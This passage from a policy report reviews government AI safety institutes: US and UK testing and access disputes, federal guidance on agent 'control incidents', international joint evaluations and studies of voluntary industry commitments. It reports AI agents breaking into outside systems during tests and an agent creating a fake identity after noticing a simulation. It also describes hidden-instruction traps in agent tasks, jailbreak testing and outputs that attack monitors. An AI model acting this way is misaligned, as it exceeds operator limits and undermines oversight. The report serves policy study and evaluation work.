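### The US institute's names and directors

The American institute, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, has had three names in three years. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, a few months after the UK renamed its own institute, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name doesn't mean the institute now studies only AI that is more intelligent than people.

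AISI's report on Mythos 5 concerned an AI system doing things that nobody had approved, which is a safety problem by most definitions, and the US institute wrote guidance on the same problem in October 2026. Opinio Juris had taken the first two renamings as a sign that both institutes had narrowed their work to security risks, which was a fair reading in 2025 but fits less well now.

Leadership changes have probably harmed the US institute more than name changes. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher took over as director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to Associated Press.

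In June, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out Trump's new executive order on AI testing. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman didn't address the instruction directly but said the whole administration was working closely together. The institute kept evaluating models internally. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

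Some of the institute's strongest defenders were the companies it tests. OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised its testing as sophisticated. This support may be partly self-interested, because a developer that already knows the testers at a civilian agency may prefer them to national security officials, who could judge a model too risky and slow its release. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency could slow deployment and hinder innovation.

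Two reports in the autumn suggested that the White House was taking more direct control. On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the institute. A White House official said the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

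On 8 November, Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the discussions and spoke anonymously. The two stories have different sources and differ in detail, but both report that some of the institute's staff would answer to the White House. Neither describes a formal transfer of the whole institute, which remains part of the Commerce Department.

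Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the institute's findings to please technology companies. Others think that working closer to Trump could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. Neither news report gives an example of a finding that officials changed, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice such a change while the institute publishes no model assessments.

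### The unpublished US testing framework

The executive order behind the June halt (EO 14409) created a second route by which the US government can see a model early. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu describes how it should work. A small group of national security officials builds classified tests of a model's ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach a classified threshold and so become "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developer for access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure.

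The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised its AI testing framework. It didn't publish the document or the measures testers would use, and it gave no date for companies to start, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, stressed that companies can decline to take part. CAISI has some role in the framework, but some officials complained in June that the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing.

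The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed set of hacking tasks might help an attacker. But the government could still publish the rules, so that companies and the public know who decides, how long a review may take and what happens if a model reaches the threshold.

Liu mainly objects that the NSA director both helps to set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no independent expert can catch an error. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work with the agencies, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners,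 because early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order doesn't explain how a company qualifies for it. Extra review would take time and money, but Liu thinks this is manageable.

### The October incident guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. CAISSI helped write them. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The National Law Review calls the guidance the first federal effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of AI agents.

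The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. The AI system itself causes the problem, unlike in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where a computer system is attacked. An unauthorised payment or message to an outsider can count, even if the agent hacks nothing. A "near-miss" is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

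The word "uninstructed" limits this definition to cases in which an agent departed from its task without anyone directing it to, which are the cases that worry safety researchers most. If an attacker hides a command on a web page and an agent reads and obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, because the attacker told the agent to do it. In practice, investigators may find it hard to tell whether a strange action began with a hidden command, an ambiguous instruction or the model itself.

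The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should design their controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, and that a model's output may contain an attack on the system monitoring it. After an incident, they should shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones and keep the model's weights and logs as evidence. They should restart only after checking that the repaired controls would have caught the original incident, for instance by replaying it.

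Developers should also warn anyone whose systems an agent has compromised and make the reports that existing laws require. The agencies ask them to share details of incidents and near-misses voluntarily with CAISSI and the NSA. This would tell CAISSI about failures that short tests before release would not reveal. The guidance has no legal force, but The National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Courts or insurers might then put some pressure on companies to follow the practices.

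Associated Press wrote in November that CAISSI "has stopped publishing its research", less than a month after this guidance appeared. The institute had also released a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, with the data company Scale AI in October. AP's statement is wrong if it covers everything the institute produces. But the June instruction concerned assessments of particular models, and neither publication is one of those. The guidance covers how companies should handle an incident, and the benchmark gives them a way to measure a model. The missing reports would show the public how a named product performed in a government test.

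### The dispute over British access

AISI's access to models improved a good deal after April 2024, when Politico reported that three of four major developers had yet to give it pre-release access. By the end of the 2025–26 financial year, it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, although that total includes tests both before and after release. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's models, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

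In the same month, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which essentially barred foreign users. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. It did not give AISI the model for testing before release, though it did give access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report relayed by IT Pro. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

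Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI could still test models that marked jumps in capability across the industry, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI can follow the general trend without testing every minor update, but it can't vouch for the safeguards of a model it hasn't had access to.

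On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

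A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and secure US systems before partners received them. The concern had some basis, since the newest models could hack into outside systems and a government would want to repair its own defences first. The official also claimed this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra before the model's release earlier in the month, unless the American review of Astra had already finished or the White House had agreed to an exception.

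In principle, the request only put AISI second in the queue, but a delay can have the same effect as a refusal. If American agencies finish their review shortly before a launch, British testers get the model at about the same time as its customers, too late to find problems first. The length of the American review therefore mattered as much to AISI as whether it would eventually get access.

The timing was awkward for Burnham, who was at the United Nations in New York that week promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety and the UK as an honest broker between other countries. His officials played down the request and insisted that the two governments were working closely. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models.

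Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the interruption lasted 17 days. The Politico and Telegraph reports were also 17 days apart, so the figure may reflect the gap between the two stories more than how long AISI went without models. When the Politico report appeared, Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI for more than three weeks.

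It's also unclear which models AISI regained access to. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan's announcement is good evidence that the White House no longer objected to early British testing, but it doesn't show that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or the models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched in September.

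Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about whether any outcome would last, NDTV Profit reported. He was still very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

### Whether access should be a legal right

AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. The Labour government elected in 2024 planned a bill that would have made the institute an arm's-length body, further from ministers' control, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Instead, the institute moved closer to the prime minister and got no new powers. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* that researchers and lawmakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September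 2026 again called for a statutory footing for AISI and for licences for advanced AI.

The best argument for a legal right of access is that a company can withdraw voluntary access when testing matters most. A developer that suspects a serious problem with its model has more reason to refuse AISI than one whose model is safe. The law could also treat all companies alike, so that developers who cooperate don't lose time to rivals who don't. It could settle in advance how early testers get a model and whether they may switch off its safeguards. Testers would also have less reason to soften a critical report for fear of losing access to the next model.

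Legislation could also make the institute itself more accountable. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet the committee (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI then offered a date in the conference recess, when members would be away. This may just have been poor scheduling. But a law that gave AISI powers over companies could also set out its duties to Parliament, including regular reports on the tests it has run and the models it could not get access to.

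Supporters of the voluntary system can point out that it has worked fairly well for most of AISI's existence. The institute has tested dozens of models without a statute, and its staff can talk to a company's engineers as colleagues. Under a legal duty, the company's lawyers might manage the relationship and hand over only what the law required. A statute could also go out of date quickly, because Parliament would have to define which models it covered and what access meant. A definition written around chatbots, for example, might have left out the step-by-step records that testers need for agents.

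Mandatory tests can also burden companies by delaying launches, and small developers may find the paperwork harder to handle than large ones would. A company might release its model later in the UK than elsewhere, or not at all, to avoid the test. The UK has no major frontier developer of its own, so almost all the companies it regulated would be foreign, with other markets to choose from.

A British law could not easily have secured access to Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic offered the model only to a set of American organisations and Parliament would have had little power over a product not on sale in the UK. The law might have covered Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models if their developers wanted British customers. A legal duty would also have given those companies a reason to refuse an informal request from the White House. But if Washington had replaced the request with a binding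 export restriction, as it had done in June, the companies would have had to obey American law or leave the British market.

A legal right would therefore protect AISI much better against an unwilling company than against an unwilling American government. It would still be worth having, particularly for models on sale to the British public. The law could set a minimum, such as access before a British launch, while companies continued to share unfinished models voluntarily for testing under private agreements. Narayan told Reuters in August that he would consider regulation if it became a better way to maintain Britain's insight into frontier AI, Sandle reported, but he did not propose a bill.

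Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to depend less on early access to models. They want it to help British testing companies become trusted providers and to deepen its research on subjects such as how to identify and trace AI agents. Much of this work could continue even if every American developer stopped sharing its models. But it would not show ministers whether the next model is safe to release, and helping testing companies in this way would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit.

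## What the institutes do together between summits

When two institutes test the same model and get different results, ministers can't tell which to believe. Since 2024, the national institutes have aimed much of their joint work at solving this problem. They work through a ten-member network, which has published three joint tests and some guidance on evaluating models.

### From the Seoul statement to a network of ten

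In their statement of intent, published by the UK government in May 2024, the leaders in Seoul shared an "ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They suggested, without committing to any of it, that the partners might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents and create evaluations together.

Germany and Italy backed the statement but did not become founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In September 2024, the US government announced that Kenya would be the last founding member, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China and India are not members, although India has an institute and hosted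 the 2026 summit.

In their mission statement, quoted in NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the members called the Network a "forum", and they gave it no power over themselves or companies. They chose four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and sharing information with more countries. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Governments and charities pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, including $1 million from the AI Safety Fund, a collaboration between leading developers and philanthropists.

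The United States was the first chair, and the UK has been coordinator since December 2025. The directors often meet alongside large AI research conferences, as they did in Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego that December and Seoul in July 2026. One or two institutes usually lead a project, while the others contribute what they can.

### A name without "safety"

In December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described this as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), suggests instead that the members were retreating from safety.

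There is some evidence for a retreat. The UK and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their institutes' names that year. The members had founded the Network to work on risks and ways to reduce them, but when British officials announced its new name, they talked about trust, adoption, jobs and business opportunities.

The Network had concentrated on measurement from the start. The institutes ran their first joint test, a year before the renaming, to learn about testing methods rather than to produce new safety results. The new name therefore describes their joint work fairly accurately. By changing the name, they mainly gave up a public statement of why they were measuring these models. Without it, they may find it easier to drop the more worrying subjects later.

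### The first joint test: three institutes, one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They wanted to find out why testers get different results, so they could use public benchmarks even though they knew two of them were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

Teams from Singapore, the UK and the United States tested the same model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. Each team showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore first reported a score of 89.9%, while the UK got 94.8% and the United States 96.4% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to their limits on answer length and the way their software extracted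 the final result. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote their prompts differently. The American team spent extra time refining detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering. It scored 82.7, while Singapore and the UK, which used basic instructions, scored 77.5 and 73.3. Careful prompting gives a better idea of the most a model can do, while basic prompting may be closer to what an ordinary user would get. The difference matters a great deal when testing for a dangerous capability, because a tester who makes little effort could wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

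The American team also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### The second: ten languages and an unreliable judge

Singapore and Japan led the main part of the second exercise, which the Network published during the week of the Paris summit in February 2025. It covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two more models with downloadable weights, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

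Singapore ran all the tests, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups. A third AI model then judged whether each response was acceptable, and human reviewers checked its decisions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two tested models gave acceptable responses 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average, but does not disclose which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. However, English did worse than other languages on privacy.

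The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu ones. Most often, it passed a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model gave practical advice and suggested talking to a lawyer. The judge passed the response because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought the level of detail encouraged the user to go ahead. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have overestimated some of the safeguards.

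Human judgement was hard to standardise too. Canada's reviewers translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the responses by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did.

In the cybersecurity part, the UK tested Mistral Large on a public benchmark and on one that France had built for its own use. Having learned from the first exercise, the institutes agreed on their prompts beforehand, which saved time when they compared results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

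### The third: agents with simulated tools

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was about AI agents. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

For the first part, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages and gave the agents simulated tools so no real person could lose money or data. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger, or a list of tweets to post, one of which included a password. The larger of the two models passed about 46% of its tasks on average, and the smaller about 23%.

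These figures don't measure how often an agent behaves safely, because an agent could fail without doing harm if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools. Such failures were common. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It might have acted differently if it had thought the application was real. The two AI judges were less reliable than in the second exercise, disagreeing with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and language.

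In the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two models hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference. Making the output more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. When the testers doubled one model's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, it solved almost no additional problems. Running ten attempts at each task instead of five made the results hardly more certain.

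An institute with little money could use these results to run cheaper tests, although two models are too few to settle the matter. The results also qualify the first exercise's lesson that small differences in method can have a large effect. Some differences do, but testers need experiments like this one to identify them.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the Network had still published only three joint exercises by October 2026, so its newest joint results were more than a year old. The paper uses the published reports to identify each member's role. Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three exercises. The United States co-led the first, contributed some analysis to the second and had no recorded role in the third, although the testers used an American version of one of the hacking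 benchmarks.

Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring method. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. The AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers could catch errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the judges. No Indian institute took part.

Adan and colleagues want every participant to get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. They acknowledge that Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles and that the reports may omit some work. Ten institutes running identical tests would also be wasteful. But a country that can't rerun a test has to trust the country that can, so the results would be more credible if more countries could rerun the tests.

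### The 2026 papers on evaluation

After the third exercise, the members put more of their effort into written guidance. In February 2026 they set out eight points of consensus, in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
- Publish enough about the methods for others to repeat the work.
- Match the testing effort to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use.
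- Check the quality of the design and the results, for instance by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- State the uncertainty and make the test conditions realistic.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Most of this is ordinary good science, but the joint tests had shown how easily skilled teams could get different answers without it.

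The members left five questions open. Should an evaluation start from a theory of how a capability could lead to real harm? What should testers with limited time and money do first? Which details should they keep secret? How flexible should report templates be? How should they test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, as well as the model inside it?

In July, the institutes completed their first best practice document. NAAIMES (2026), as the Network now abbreviates its name, wrote it for third-party evaluators, who assess models for governments and businesses. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that it covers automated evaluations, in which software or another model scores the answers. The guidance advises evaluators to define their objective, choose suitable benchmarks, keep the settings and scoring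 comparable, try repeatedly to bring out a model's abilities, and keep logs. It builds on an earlier NIST document, so American work still strongly influenced the Network after the United States gave up the chair.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises papers by three members on the open questions. France's institute advised testers with few resources to ask first which decision the results could change, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold dangerous biological or cyber test data and details of successful jailbreaks. Singapore's institute recommended testing a complete system under realistic conditions and examining both its results and how it reaches them. The members plan to work on agents next.

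### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report for the summits. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred researchers contribute, with advice from a panel nominated by governments and international organisations. An interim version came out shortly before the Seoul summit, the first full edition before Paris, and the second before New Delhi. Delegates can therefore start from the same account of the research. In Seoul, leaders said they intended to use it to "guide and align" their policies "where appropriate".

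The report reviews existing evidence about what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. It doesn't test unreleased models, certify products or recommend particular policies, so a government can accept all its findings without acting on them.

### The partnership between the UK and Canada

Two governments that trust each other can share information they might not want to discuss in a group of ten. On 13 October 2026, the UK and Canada renewed the partnership their institutes had begun in May 2024. The UK had just been through its dispute with Washington over access to new models, which probably made other allies more valuable to it.

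According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will work on compatible security standards, share more information about AI security and hold regular exchanges on frontier models and how to evaluate them. They can send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The institutes will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the governments gave no budget or timetable.

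Canada could benefit considerably if AISI shares what it learns from testing unreleased models. But AISI's agreements with the companies may limit what it can pass on.

### Whether companies use any of this work

Some of the joint work is addressed to companies. In a section for model developers, Vij and colleagues advised them to train and test models with material written in the languages of the countries where they operate, and cautioned them about responses that begin with a warning and then help with something harmful. Canada's institute included developers among the evaluators covered by the principles in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* is partly for companies' in-house testers. All of this is advice, and the Network's main best practice document is for outside evaluators.

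No company is publicly known to have adopted any of this work. The institutes named no adopters when they announced their guidance, though they would have had good reason to. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, cites the Network's multilingual tests as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English. The citation suggests interest, but it doesn't show that any developer has changed a model or a testing procedure because of the results. The best practice document is also too new for a lack of adopters to prove much.

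Before the Network first met, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) urged it in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* to seek consensus on companies' safety frameworks. This would have brought the Network's work much closer to the promises companies made in Seoul. Its 2026 guidance instead covers how to measure a model, which could help an outsider judge whether the model has reached a threshold.

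## Why a voluntary promise might change what a company does, and how to tell

No authority can fine a company for breaking a Seoul commitment, so the commitments can change what a company does only through its own interests, its staff or the people who watch it. Researchers have studied for decades whether voluntary promises work in other industries, mostly by looking at pollution, and they disagree.

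### How a promise without penalties could work

A public promise gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. Before Seoul, a developer could tell a journalist that it had no plans to write a safety framework, but a signatory that said so after the deadline would be admitting that it had broken a promise. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the US chemical industry, King and Lenox describe how a trade association can embarrass a member, for instance by revealing its poor record in a closed meeting of chief executives. Companies with better records have a reason to add to the pressure, because the public may blame the whole industry for one firm's accident.

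A promise may also reassure a developer that its rivals will take the same precautions. Suppose two developers each earn 3 if both test their models properly and 2 if neither does. If only one tests, it loses customers and earns 0. If its rival earns 2.5 by skipping the tests, each developer does best to test as long as it expects the other to, so exchanging promises may be enough. If the rival earns 4 instead, each developer earns more by breaking its promise, whatever the other does. Even in the first case, each has to be able to see whether the other is testing, and the Seoul text appoints nobody to check.

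A promise can help employees who already wanted their company to keep it. A safety team that needs another two weeks can point to a text its chief executive approved. King and Lenox describe a similar process in which an industry code brings new values and routines into the companies that adopt it. These companies can also learn better methods from each other, which helps most when the safer method also saves money.

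Companies may behave better to persuade legislators that a new law is unnecessary. The Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, about Andrew King's research, lists pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation among the things that make self-regulation effective. This motive weakens when regulation seems less likely. Vance's speech in Paris probably had that effect on American developers, although they still faced new rules in the EU.

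Finally, legislators may copy a voluntary promise into law. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that once a company has published its thresholds, its competitors will find it harder to argue that nobody can write them. A promise could therefore matter a great deal later, even if most signatories ignored it at first.

### How it could fail

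A promise is easiest to keep when the company already does what it promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates the first safety framework to September 2023. That was eight months before the Seoul summit, so some signatories already had one when they signed.

Vague wording has much the same result. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their frameworks, even for decisions as important as pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing it at one meeting, even if it then continues development.

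Free riding is a risk because signatories share the credit. If most of them work hard and the public comes to trust the industry, a company that did little benefits too. Careless companies may even be the most eager to sign, since they have the most to gain from looking like everyone else. After an accident, a member can use its membership as evidence that it took proper care, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen".

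If a company makes a promise but changes nothing, the public could be worse off than if it had promised nothing. Wang, Huang and colleagues warn in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that such a commitment can give the illusion of significant action. Regulators and journalists who believe the company has acted may stop asking questions.

### Responsible Care: no less pollution, but fewer accidents

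In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Five years later, the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care and required its members to adopt it. The programme has over 100 management practices, but it originally let members set their own targets and assess their own progress, and it did not require outside verification. When King and Lenox wrote their study around 2000, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. The Seoul commitments have a similar design.

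King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996 and weighted their emissions by toxicity. Companies in the programme tended to be dirtier than others of their size and type. They improved no faster than non-members, and more slowly in some of the statistical models. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at the total could have called the programme a success. Non-members' improvement sped up after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards them.

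A comparison like this can mislead because companies choose whether to join. If those that find it hardest to cut pollution are more likely to join, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which would make joining cheaper for the whole company. That pressure would not directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana, so a change there is more likely to be due to membership. They found no reduction in pollution from the programme, and in their final estimate, for 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

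The same two researchers got a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. Members may have worked harder on accidents because an accident can wreck a company's own plant, whereas the neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions.

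In 2005 the programme made third-party certification mandatory. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that this change had no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Accidents are rare, so a modest effect would be hard to detect, but the result is a reason not to assume that an outside auditor will make a weak scheme effective.

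Responsible Care may have done more to improve the chemical industry's reputation than to reduce its pollution. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members could therefore get much of what they wanted from the programme without polluting less.

### The 33/50 programme: a target met early

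The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme in 1991. It aimed to cut releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. Companies could drop out without a penalty, and the EPA did not require any of them to meet a target of its own. It offered publicity, certificates and technical advice. Roughly 1,300 companies joined, and by the EPA's count the country reached the final goal a year early, according to Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* *Effective?*

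Personal attention from officials seems to have helped the EPA recruit companies. The agency consulted extensively with the first 555 companies it invited, and at one point as many as 60% of them were taking part. *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, a 1994 article in *Resources* by the economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason, reports that of the roughly 6,000 companies invited afterward, fewer than 15% joined. The first group also included the largest polluters, who had more reason to join. Summits give ministers a similar chance to court a few large companies, which may explain how ministers collect signatures so quickly.

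The programme's headline result was misleading. According to *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, 40% of the reductions had taken place before the programme existed, and companies outside it reported 26%. Other rules were also pushing emissions down. Two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and an international treaty already required countries to phase them out (Bi and Khanna, 2008, *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*). Companies also knew that stricter air pollution standards were coming.

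Arora and Cason nevertheless found signs of a real effect by comparing the 17 chemicals with others that companies had to report. Between 1988 and 1990, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 16% and releases of the others by 24%. In the programme's first year, the targeted chemicals fell by 21% and the others by 8%. This suggests that companies gave the targeted chemicals priority, although the coming air standards may have contributed. Non-participants also cut their releases of the targeted chemicals faster, perhaps because safer substitutes had become easier to buy.

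Later studies tried to isolate the effect of taking part. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participation led to a significant fall in the chemical industry's releases between 1991 and 1993. Vidovic and Khanna studied 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined, and found that facilities that had made their own commitment did no better than those that had not. But a head office that joined and then cleaned up all its plants would produce the same result, so their study can't rule out an effect on whole companies.

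In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) also used participation by individual facilities but found that participants cut their releases significantly faster. The effect was weaker when they used company-level data. Their earlier draft helps explain why. The participating companies in its sample owned 5,832 facilities, but only 1,033 of these had joined. Counting all of them as participants mixes the plants that made an effort with many that may not have.

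### What carries over to frontier AI

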